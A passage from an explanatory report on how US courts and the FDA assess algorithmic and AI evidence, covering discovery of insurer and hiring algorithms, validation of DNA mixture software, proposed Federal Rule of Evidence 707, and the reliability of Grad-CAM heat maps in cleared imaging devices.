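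### Access to algorithms in suits against companies

People who sue a company cannot usually rely on constitutional due process, which restrains governments. They have to get information through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant material from the other. A judge who orders discovery decides only that the material is relevant to the claims and worth the burden of producing it, not that it is a sufficient explanation.

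*The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, shows how much a challenge to an automated decision depends on the legal claim. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny coverage for care after a hospital stay. The insurer denies that the program makes coverage decisions. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and rest on the insurer's promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions.

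In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of discovery to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs. The magistrate judge refused, and in March 2026 she ordered much broader disclosure. The company had to provide documents on how nH Predict works, its developers' goals and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. It also had to name those developers and hand over its internal AI review board's records on the program.

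She did not require UnitedHealth to produce the program's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. This makes sense for a dispute about who made the decisions. If physicians approved whatever the program recommended, UnitedHealth could have broken its promise even if every recommendation was medically sound. Patients who argued that the program had miscalculated their needs would have a stronger case for seeing the rules.

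Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that UnitedHealth later got an extension until 29 April to produce tens of thousands of documents. The case was still going in August, when the patients' lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) to stop the company from adding a new defence.

Job applicants had less success against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. The applicants allege that the software rejected people aged 40 and over because of their age. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge in California refused to make Workday hand over data from its bias tests. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data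 Disclosure* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood). She also denied the applicants a second category of evidence, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

Privilege is a bigger obstacle than trade secrecy. A judge can let the other side's expert see a trade secret if the expert keeps it confidential, but privileged material normally stays out of the case. A company that has its lawyers run its bias tests may therefore be able to withhold the results from the people it rejected. Those people could still try to prove discrimination with their own analysis of who passed the screening, if they can get the data.

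Across these cases, the three demands have fared as follows:

| Case | Knowing the factors | Recomputing the result | Inspecting the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis, Wisconsin | Answers disclosed, weights withheld | Not possible | Not disclosed |
| Houston teachers | General description only | Judge supported the claim | Not ordered |
| Idaho care budgets | Granted, with individual reasons | Granted | Granted by agreement |
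| SyRI, Netherlands | Withheld, and the law fell | No individual result at issue | Not ordered |
| Italian teachers | Required | Not separately decided | Ordered by a lower court in 2017 |
| UnitedHealth | Documents on how the program works | Rules and data refused | Refused |

### Whether code helps the person affected

One objection to releasing code is that few people can read it. In Idaho, a coordinator who helped people with their care plans testified that most of her clients could not even read the notice about their budgets. A copy of the software would have been useless to them. They needed a short statement of what had changed and someone to help them appeal. The judge ordered the state to make sure each of them had a suitable representative.

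But a representative can hire an expert. The state asked the judge to exclude work investigating the budget software from the plaintiffs' legal fees. He refused because understanding the software had been "crucial" to the arguments they had won. This is good evidence that disclosure can help people who never look at what their lawyers receive. Defendants in criminal cases have sought the source code of DNA software for the same reason.

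Expert help is expensive. The Idaho judge awarded just over $400,000 in fees to the plaintiffs, 16 people who sued on behalf of about 3,600. One person disputing one budget could hardly have paid for that work, and a union brought the Houston case. A right to inspect code is therefore most useful to groups, while someone acting alone would usually gain more from a clear list of reasons.

The information a challenger needs may also lie outside the code. Loomis's expert complained that the sentencing court did not know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with, or even whether those people lived in Wisconsin. Northpointe could have answered that in a sentence. In Houston, the missing information included other students' test results, and in Idaho it was the state's records of how it had built the software.

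Secrecy is easier to justify for some systems than for others. Someone committing benefit fraud could use SyRI's indicators to avoid detection, but Loomis could not change his past arrests by learning how much they counted. Even for fraud detection, the government could show the model in confidence to the challengers' expert, who could test it without publishing the indicators.

The harder problem is that a supplier may prefer to withdraw, as the manual's owner did in Idaho. A public body then has to find another tool or go back to human decisions, which may be no more accurate. It could avoid much of this by settling the terms of access in the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

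## Validation and expert testimony for machine evidence

The plaintiffs in Idaho and Houston wanted to see how a program worked so they could challenge its results. At a trial, one side may instead want to use a program's results as evidence, for example to show that a defendant handled a gun. The judge then has to decide whether those results are reliable enough for a jury to hear.

Courts have considered the validation of machine evidence most fully for software that interprets mixed DNA. Appeals courts have let prosecutors use this software largely because laboratories had tested it on samples with known contributors. They have disagreed about whether the defence should also see the source code.

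### How judges test expert evidence

Under Rule 702, the party offering expert testimony must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions on data, methods and their application. Rulemakers added that standard of proof to the text in 2023. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the conditions as questions of weight, admitting doubtful testimony and letting the jury decide how much of it to believe.

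In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court suggested several questions for judges to consider:

- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it and published their findings?
- How often does it give wrong answers?
- Do any standards control how people use it?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

Some states, including New York and Washington, still use an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court refused to admit evidence from an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, courts mainly consider whether experts in the relevant field generally accept a method. A court could therefore admit a popular method with weak testing or exclude a new one with excellent results.

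None of these questions is about whether anyone can explain a particular result. A judge may still need some explanation to answer them, because without knowing roughly what a method does, it is hard to tell whether earlier tests of it cover the present case.

### What DNA mixture software computes

If several people have touched a gun, a swab from it may contain DNA from all of them. A laboratory measures the DNA at about twenty locations on the genome. At each one a person has two variants, one from each parent. In a mixture, different people's variants overlap, and the fainter ones may not show up at all. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate how well each possible combination of people's variants would explain the measured signal. They report a likelihood ratio:

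likelihood ratio = probability of the signal if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the signal if an unknown person contributed instead

Suppose that at one location, after the software has accounted for the gun's owner, variants 16 and 17 are left over from one other person. That person could have three possible pairs:

| Possible pair | Fit with the signal | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
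| 16 and 17 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 16 and 16 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 17 and 17 | 0.1 | 1% |

If the suspect has 16 and 17, the top of the ratio is 0.8. The bottom is the average fit for a random person, which is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.037, so the ratio is about 22. The software multiplies the ratios from separate locations, so five locations like this one would give a combined ratio of about 4.7 million.

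The population shares come from databases, but the fit figures come from the software's model of how DNA signals behave. The fit figures matter most when a match is weak. A suspect with two copies of variant 16 would get a ratio of 2.7, which counts slightly against him. If the software had given that pair a fit of 0.01 instead of 0.1, his ratio would be 0.3, which counts in his favour.

A ratio of 4.7 million means the DNA should multiply the odds that the suspect touched the gun by 4.7 million. The resulting odds also depend on the other evidence in the case, so they are not necessarily 4.7 million to one.

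### Three courts and two programs

In *United States v. Gissantaner*, police found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's housemate. Gissantaner had a felony conviction, so he could not lawfully possess a gun. The DNA on the pistol came from three people, and STRmix attributed 7% of it to someone whose profile matched his, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge excluded this evidence, but the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed in 2021.

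The appeals court applied the *Daubert* factors one by one. Laboratories could test STRmix by mixing DNA from known people and checking its results. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed it, and many forensic laboratories, including the FBI's, used it. In one study of 300,000 people whose DNA was not in the mixtures, STRmix excluded them 99.1% of the time.

*People v. Wakefield* was a New York murder case in which the software TrueAllele linked John Wakefield to DNA on the cord used to strangle the victim. He argued that the trial judge should not have admitted the results without giving the defence the source code. New York's highest court disagreed in 2022. Most crime laboratories had not yet adopted this kind of software when the trial judge considered it, but the court held that validation studies, published research and the software's use elsewhere showed it was generally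 accepted, and that the code was not needed to establish this. The court also rejected the argument that the program was a witness whom Wakefield had a constitutional right to confront, because TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, had testified and been cross-examined.

A year earlier, a New Jersey appeals court had reached the opposite decision on source code in *State v. Pickett*. Prosecutors wanted to use TrueAllele to connect Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting. Perlin's company offered to let a defence expert read the code under supervision and take handwritten notes, with $1 million in liability for a leak. It said that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The judges granted the defence fuller access under a protective order so that it could prepare for a *Frye* hearing. Under the ruling, a defendant must first show a particular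 need for the code.

These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the New York court was reviewing a completed trial, while the New Jersey court was deciding what the defence could examine before trial. But the courts disagreed about how much validation can prove. The New Jersey judges thought a sound scientific method was not enough if the programmers had made mistakes when they turned it into software.

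In 2015 the authorities in Queensland, Australia, discovered a coding fault in STRmix that had affected results in 60 criminal cases. In New York, a defence expert who gained access to a different program, FST, found that an undisclosed function discarded some data. A validation study can catch a fault that affects its samples, but may easily miss one that appears only under unusual conditions. The figure of eight and a half years is also a weak argument for secrecy, since an expert looking for faults would start with the parts of the code most relevant to the case.

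### What the error rates cover

The study cited in *Gissantaner* is good evidence that STRmix rarely implicates people who were not in a mixture, but it is much weaker evidence for the figure of 49 million.

If the software's model is correct, the average likelihood ratio for people who did not contribute is exactly 1. The ratio is a signal's probability if the person contributed, divided by its probability if the person did not. The average for non-contributors multiplies each possible signal's ratio by that second probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves the first probability. Across all possible signals, those remaining probabilities add up to 1. At most one non-contributor in 49 million should therefore get a ratio of 49 million or more, because a larger share would push the average above 1.

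Among 300,000 non-contributors, the expected number with a ratio that high is therefore at most 0.006. Even if such ratios were a hundred times more common than they should be, the study would more likely than not have found none. The study could directly check whether STRmix gives moderately high ratios to non-contributors, but confidence in the most extreme ratios depends on the model.

Test conditions also matter. In 2016 President Obama's science advisers concluded that studies had established the validity of such software for mixtures of up to three people, with the minor contributor supplying at least 20% of the DNA. The share attributed to Gissantaner was 7%. Laboratories have since published tests on harder mixtures, but a 2021 draft review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation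 was.

A laboratory may also have to validate the software on its own equipment. In 2016 a New York judge excluded STRmix results from the trial of Oral Hillary, who was accused of killing a 12-year-old boy, because the state police laboratory had not done this. An earlier TrueAllele analysis in the same case had produced no statistical support for a match.

The Sixth Circuit decided *Gissantaner* before the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. Since the amendment, a defendant alleged to have contributed a small share of a DNA mixture has a somewhat better argument that the judge, not the jury, should decide whether the laboratory's validation tests covered samples like the one in his case.

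### Evidence that judges rejected

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defendant in a triple murder case near Seattle wanted to show the jury a phone video that an expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. The state's expert found that the enhanced version had sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so the software had supplied most of them. The defence expert had experience making videos but no forensic training, and did not know which videos the developers had used to train the software. The judge applied *Frye* and excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts did not accept the method. He also feared a "trial within a trial" about a process that nobody could review.

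In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute about a family trust, an expert had used the chatbot Microsoft Copilot to check his estimate of how much a trustee had cost the trust by keeping a property in the Bahamas. He could not remember what he had asked it, say which sources it had used or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot on three computers what a $250,000 investment would have grown to and got three different answers, from $948,209.63 to slightly more than $951,000.

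The answers differed by only about 0.3%, which might not matter much in an estimate of damages. The judge was more troubled that nobody had shown Copilot to be reliable. There was no jury, and he also found the expert's calculations unreliable for other reasons. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing on whether to admit it.

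Neither expert could supply what had supported TrueAllele in *Wakefield*: published tests of the program on similar tasks and a witness who understood it. The defence in *Puloka* might have done better with a study showing that the software rarely changed what people could see in footage of that quality, even if nobody could explain each new pixel.

Two rulings from 2025 involved a simpler failure, citation errors made by chatbots. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on misinformation, because it cited articles that GPT-4o had invented. In a copyright case against Anthropic, a magistrate judge in California struck a paragraph from an employee's declaration after the company's chatbot, Claude, had given a real article the wrong title and authors. Validating the chatbots would not have saved the excluded testimony, because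 each witness had vouched for a citation that was easy to check.

Relying on AI can also hurt an expert in front of a jury. CBS News reported in *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) that this happened to a witness in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create his report. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says the few reported decisions on AI-generated evidence show uncertainty about how the traditional rules apply.

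### SHAP and LIME as evidence

None of these decisions concerned SHAP or LIME, the methods that assign each input a share of a model's output. A lender accused of discrimination might offer a SHAP analysis to show that income, and not a stand-in for race, drove its refusals. A judge who drew on the DNA cases would find the comparison only partly helpful:

| *Daubert* factor | DNA mixture software | SHAP on a credit model |
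|---|---|---|
| Testing | Laboratories know who contributed to their test samples | Researchers usually do not know the true reasons for a refusal |
| Publication | More than 50 articles on STRmix by the time of *Gissantaner* | A large literature, including strong criticism |
| Error rate | 0.9% false inclusions in one study | Depends on which test of accuracy the expert chooses |
| Standards | Laboratory guidelines and internal validation | No official rule for choosing a reference group |
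| General acceptance | Wide use for one purpose | Wide use, with disagreement about what the results mean |

The error rate would be the hardest to establish. SHAP did well on FinRegLab's lookalike test but reversed few refusals, so opposing experts could each cite the result that suited them. LIME would be harder to defend because it barely beat chance on complex models.

A cross-examiner would have plenty to ask about the choice of reference group, because it can change the leading reason for a refusal. An expert who used one group would have to justify it, and the testimony would be much more convincing if several groups had given the same answer.

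Scholars disagree about how far courts should trust such explanations. The law professor Ashley Deeks argued in 2019 that judges could improve explainable AI by demanding it case by case, because developers would learn what different legal settings require. Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen, who are more sceptical, argue that explaining a black box with a second, simpler model can give people a false sense that they understand the first. Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem in criminal cases by having the government use interpretable models unless it can justify an opaque one.

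The sceptics' argument is strongest when a party offers SHAP as a complete account of why a model made a decision. It is weaker against a narrow claim that an expert can check another way. In a dispute over whether a lender's model used an applicant's postcode, for example, an expert with access to the model can change the postcode and see whether the result changes. SHAP could help the expert choose which inputs to test, but its weaknesses would matter less because the testimony would rely on the test results.

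### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

Rule 702 governs an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly govern someone who enters a question, prints the answer and knows nothing about how the system works. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

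A party can already use a written certificate to show that a computer record is authentic, meaning that it is what the party says it is. An authentic record can still be wrong, for example if it is a genuine printout from a face recognition system that picked the wrong person.

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has studied AI since 2023. In November 2024 it agreed to develop a rule applying Rule 702's standards to machine output, according to Debevoise's *Federal Judicial Conference to Revise Rules of Evidence to Address AI Risks* (2025). The committee considered amending Rule 702 itself, but that rule had just changed, and a provision about machines would have been hard to draft and out of place in a general rule. In May 2025 it voted 8–1, with the Justice Department dissenting, to publish a separate Rule 707 for comment, Proskauer reports.

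The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers (ACTL) endorsed the proposed rule because AI outputs often work like expert testimony. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing expert rules already covered sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio (2026). Those rules do cover such analysis when an expert testifies, but the proposal was about cases in which no expert does.

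Some critics feared the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would better separate an opinion about a defendant's DNA from, say, an automatic record of when someone made a phone call.

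One witness in a U.S. Courts (2026) hearing packet objected to borrowing from Rule 702 at all, because its wording describes human experts. Without that rule as a model, the committee would have had to write separate standards for machines. Others worried that separate standards would subject the same output to different rules depending on whether an expert presented it.

### Whether validation should be enough

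Commenters disagreed most sharply about whether courts should ever admit AI output without an expert to lay the foundation. Some wanted to require an expert every time. Others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, or that future systems might validate themselves.

In May 2026 the committee chose a compromise. The redraft that Furman reproduces covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. The party offering the output would have to meet Rule 702's conditions and would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances", a court could rely on other proof. The party would also have to give its opponent fair notice.

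The redraft applies to "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That definition is still broad enough to include a simple credit scorecard. The redraft replaces the exemption for basic scientific instruments with one for facts that a judge can accept without proof.

The committee's accompanying note adds several things for judges to consider:

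- whether the training data represents the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system, for example through research licences
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works

In *Weber*, Copilot would have done badly on most of this list. STRmix and TrueAllele have much better validation records, but a defendant who could not get the source code or run the software on his own test samples could use the last two points to challenge them.

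The note also addresses systems that nobody can explain. It attributes the problem to a machine having "developed the ability to program itself", a loose description of machine learning, since training adjusts a model's numbers by a procedure that people wrote. According to the note, a court should usually find that such a system's method is not reliable enough. But the party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

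Under this approach, validation could make up for a missing explanation of a particular result. It would replace the expert only in exceptional cases, and according to the note, parties would ordinarily find the requirements "impossible to meet" without an expert.

Expert testimony is still useful because an error rate applies only to the conditions of the test, and someone has to say whether the case resembles them. In *Gissantaner*, for example, a judge needed to know whether studies had covered contributors who supplied as little as 7% of the DNA. An expert could answer that without being able to trace every step of the calculation. The opposing lawyer could also question the expert about samples that the developers had left out, which a printed report would not allow.

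Requiring an expert in every case would be costly, though, particularly for someone of modest means using a well-tested system in a small dispute. If independent researchers had tested the same version of the system on the same task and on similar people, an expert might do little more than repeat their results. The exception makes sense in such cases, but the redraft does not define "exceptional circumstances", so judges could differ widely about when it applies.

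A judge who admits machine evidence might still need to warn the jury about it. A party could use an expert to persuade the judge and then present the output at trial without one, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine. The note suggests telling jurors that machines make mistakes and that they should not assume a result is reliable just because a machine produced it.

### The October 2026 meeting

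The committee did not publish the redraft for another round of comments, but decided to consult technical experts at its autumn meeting first, partly to find out whether it needed a rule at all. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the same purpose for Rule 707 and a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes (convincing AI-generated fakes).

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told members that she did not believe there would be a scientific method to detect AI images. Under the draft Rule 901(c), a party who called an item fake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not genuine.

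The case for acting quickly on deepfakes is weak so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. However, the survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. Validation would not help much with these disputes, because a party offering a fake presents it as an ordinary recording rather than as the output of a system that anyone could test.

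Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. It attributes the difficulty to burdens on litigators, slow rulemaking and disagreement about how to define AI.

In a forthcoming article, Bellin proposes using the hearsay rule to fill the gap instead. That rule generally excludes statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that their contents are true. The committee thought the rule probably did not apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine. But the lack of cross-examination could just as easily be a reason to exclude the machine's statement. A larger obstacle is that the federal rules define the maker of a hearsay statement as a "person". A judge who wanted to exclude the officer's ChatGPT testimony as hearsay would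 have to read that definition broadly or wait for rulemakers to change it.

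## Image marks and heat maps in medical devices

When the FDA reviews software for reading medical scans, it looks for evidence that the software is accurate or helps clinicians read scans correctly. It has cleared many products that give no explanation. Prosecutors similarly got DNA software into court mainly by showing that laboratories had tested it.

Other products display a box or a heat map. Regulators do not endorse these displays by clearing the products, and researchers who tested heat maps directly found serious faults in them.

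### What the software can show

Suppose a program examines a mammogram and suspects cancer. It could present this to the radiologist in at least seven ways:

| Output | Example |
|---|---|
| Flag | The mammogram moves to the top of her reading list |
| Box or outline | A rectangle around a suspicious mass |
| Heat map | Colours over the regions that most influenced the result |
| Described feature | "Irregular shape" |
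| Measurement | "14 mm across" |
| Similar past case | A mammogram from a patient whose biopsy found cancer |
| Counterfactual image | The same mammogram, altered just enough that the program no longer suspects cancer |

A flag gives the doctor only the software's conclusion. A box on the image is more useful because she can look inside it and make up her own mind. But the box is often the software's answer rather than a reason for it. A program trained to find tumours produces the box directly, without showing what made that area look suspicious. A description or measurement comes closer to a reason if the software relied on it, but a program could also decide on other grounds that a mass was cancer and then measure it correctly.

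Heat maps are usually made for programs trained to label a whole image without giving a location. A separate method works backwards from the label to estimate which regions influenced it. The heat map is therefore a post hoc explanation, and it can be wrong even when the label is right.

### What cleared products show

Three researchers reviewed the FDA's public summaries for AI products that help clinicians interpret medical images, cleared from January 2016 to October 2023. They found 104 products for 37 diseases and conditions. Of these, 59% were triage tools, which flag urgent scans but do not mark findings, and 19% marked suspected lesions without scoring them.

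The researchers used a broad definition of explanation that included even a box marking a location. The most common category was still products with no explanation, followed by those that used location marks such as boxes and heat maps. Five products described features, five gave measurements and one showed similar past cases. None used counterfactual images.

The FDA's categories account for much of this. Its regulation on triage software (21 CFR 892.2080) describes a product that does not mark or highlight a specific location in the original image. A company that added a box to mark a location would be making a different type of device and would need different evidence. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage tools, so their makers had few ways to explain the software's results.

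This restriction makes some sense because the radiologist still has to read the whole scan, and a box might encourage her to look at only one part. The FDA has also had to remind health care providers that triage software for blocked brain arteries is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

A newer count found even fewer explanations. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 and analysed the 519 that seemed to contain relevant material. Only 18 disclosed an explanation method, which is 3.5% of the summaries analysed and 1.6% of those screened. The yearly share never rose above 5.5%, and in 2023 it was zero. The method was usually a generic visualisation, a heat map or a highlighted region, and five summaries used the word "explainability".

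These figures do not show that companies have been removing explanations. Salih and colleagues first searched for words such as "interpretable", so they could have missed a summary that only described a box, although they also checked some summaries by hand. They did not see the confidential files that companies send to the FDA, which may contain more. Still, a hospital comparing products would usually learn very little from the public summaries about how each one explains its results.

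### What the FDA reviews

According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, 96.2% of the 1,614 AI-enabled device authorisations up to June 2026 went through the 510(k) process, in which the FDA compares a device with its predicate. The FDA can also set "special controls", which are requirements for every device of a particular type.

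OsteoDetect is a program that looks for wrist fractures on X-rays and draws a box around them. Its maker, Imagen Technologies, used the De Novo route because there was no suitable predicate, meaning an already marketed device to compare it with. The FDA authorised the program in May 2018 and created a device type for it (21 CFR 892.2090), so later products could use it as a predicate.

The FDA's decision summary describes two studies. In the first, Imagen ran the program by itself on 1,000 X-rays and compared its answers with those of orthopaedic hand surgeons. The program detected 92.1% of the fractures and correctly cleared 90.2% of the wrists without a fracture. Imagen also checked whether the program put its box in the right place.

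The second was a reader study, in which 24 clinicians examined 200 cases with and without the program:

| | Without OsteoDetect | With OsteoDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures detected | 74.7% | 80.3% |
| Unbroken wrists correctly cleared | 88.9% | 91.4% |

For every 100 fractures, the clinicians found between five and six more with the program's help, and they also raised fewer false alarms.

The special controls for this device type require a company to test how well the software performs alone and to show that it improves its intended users' performance. The company must also describe the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs and limitations. The controls do not require the software to show a clinician why it identified a bone as broken.

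The FDA therefore had good reason to accept OsteoDetect's box as a way to mark fractures. It did not have to decide whether the box revealed anything about the program's reasoning. Clinicians in the reader study saw the box and were told that there was a fracture at the same time, so the benefit of each cannot be separated.

The evidence for triage software is usually more limited, because the main study tests the software by itself. A maker can show that its program flags most brain bleeds but not test whether radiologists understand why it flagged one. Some software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations is exempt from device review, but software that analyses medical images is not.

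### The FDA's advice on explanations

In transparency principles published in 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts asked makers to share a device's "logic", or how it reached a result, only when that information is available. A company with an opaque model can therefore still follow the principles.

The principles also recommend telling users about known biases, ways the device can fail, and patient groups underrepresented in its data. A radiologist with an unusual patient might find this more useful than a heat map. If she knew the developers had tested the software on very few people with scoliosis, for example, she would have a reason to distrust its reading of a curved spine, even if the heat map looked convincing.

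The FDA was more cautious about explanations in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. In an appendix, the FDA acknowledges that explanation tools can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in it, but warns that tools not well designed and validated for their intended users could "significantly mislead users". It therefore recommends that companies test their explanation displays as well as their predictions.

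This is the closest the FDA has come to a standard for heat maps, but the appendix does not specify a test or a passing score. The FDA also lists what companies should put in their public summaries, including the type of model, the data behind it and the statistical confidence of its predictions. The list does not include the method used to explain individual results, so companies could follow it without telling hospitals anything about heat maps.

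The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA had put completing the guidance on a second-tier list for fiscal 2026, then moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027. Even the final version would contain recommendations rather than requirements.

The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI. It did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Software that explains its output in fluent paragraphs would raise the same worry about misleading users, probably more strongly.

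### How a heat map is made

Many programs that read scans are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces a set of grids called feature maps. A feature map has high values where the network has detected a particular pattern, such as a sharp edge in an early layer or something more complicated in a later one.

The simplest gradient-based heat map shows how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A popular later method, Grad-CAM, works with the feature maps in the last convolutional layer instead. It first gives each map, k, a weight:

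αₖ = average over all cells of ∂y ÷ ∂Aₖ

Here y is the network's score for a finding such as pneumonia, and Aₖ is the value of map k in a given cell. The derivative, or gradient, is how much the score would rise for a small increase in that value. A map with a large positive weight supports the finding, and one with a negative weight counts against it. Grad-CAM then combines the maps:

heat in a cell = the larger of 0 and Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ

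Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with four cells, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.2:

| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 (weight 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Map 2 (weight −0.2) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| **Heat** | **0** | **0.5** | **0** | **1.8** |

The lower right of the image would be bright and the upper right faint. The software then enlarges this grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it on top, as *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes for chest images.

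Enlarging the grid can make the heat map look more precise than it is. A typical network reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. A small nodule might occupy a fraction of one cell. The software blends the cells into smooth colours, but it cannot add detail missing from the grid.

Grad-CAM also discards negative values, so the radiologist does not see which areas counted against pneumonia. The map shows where the network detected something but not what it detected. A bright patch over the heart could mean that the network detected an enlarged heart, fluid around the heart or pacemaker wires.

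### Heat maps compared with radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven heat map methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding on a set of chest X-rays, and the researchers treated these outlines as correct. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely human experts agree.

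The researchers turned each heat map into an outline by keeping only its hottest areas, and scored it in two ways. One was overlap:

overlap = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside either outline

If two outlines each cover 100 pixels and share 50, their overlap score is 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33. The other score, the more lenient hit rate, measured how often the heat map's hottest point fell inside the correct outline.

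In the preprint, Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places at once, roughly as one would expect from such a coarse grid. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

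A network could be very accurate and still produce a poor heat map. One network was excellent at recognising support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but the hottest point on its heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. A radiologist who judged the network by its heat maps would have greatly underestimated how well it recognised these devices.

The comparison somewhat favored the heat maps, because the researchers scored them only on X-rays where the network had correctly identified the finding. They also combined 30 networks for each test, and a single network generally located findings less well.

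However, Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the heat maps or the networks were at fault. A network might recognise a pacemaker from its wires, for example. A heat map that highlighted the wires would then correctly show what the network used but miss the radiologist's outline. The study is therefore strong evidence against using these heat maps to locate disease, but weaker evidence about whether they show what the network used.

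Four FDA scientists have proposed testing these two things separately. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, suggest four checks, in this order:

- Consistency: does the heat map stay similar when the image changes slightly?
- Plausibility: does it highlight what an expert would?
- Fidelity: does it reflect what the model actually used?
- Usefulness: does it help a clinician do the task better or faster?

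One test of a heat map's fidelity is to scramble the values the model learned in training. If the heat map stays the same, it cannot have depended on those values.

Lago and colleagues tried the first three checks on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion in a known position. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image altered the heat maps noticeably, even when the model's accuracy held steady. Of two heat-map methods, Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM on plausibility and fidelity. A company could use these checks to follow the draft guidance, but Lago and colleagues set no passing scores and state that the article is not FDA policy.

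Another option is to build a model that needs no separate heat map. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray model that classifies an image patch by patch, so its intermediate results show where it found something. On a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.907 on the ten findings from the radiologist comparison, against 0.908 for a conventional network. The small difference in this test is consistent with Cynthia Rudin's view that interpretable models need not be less accurate.

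### Whether explanations protect clinicians from biased AI

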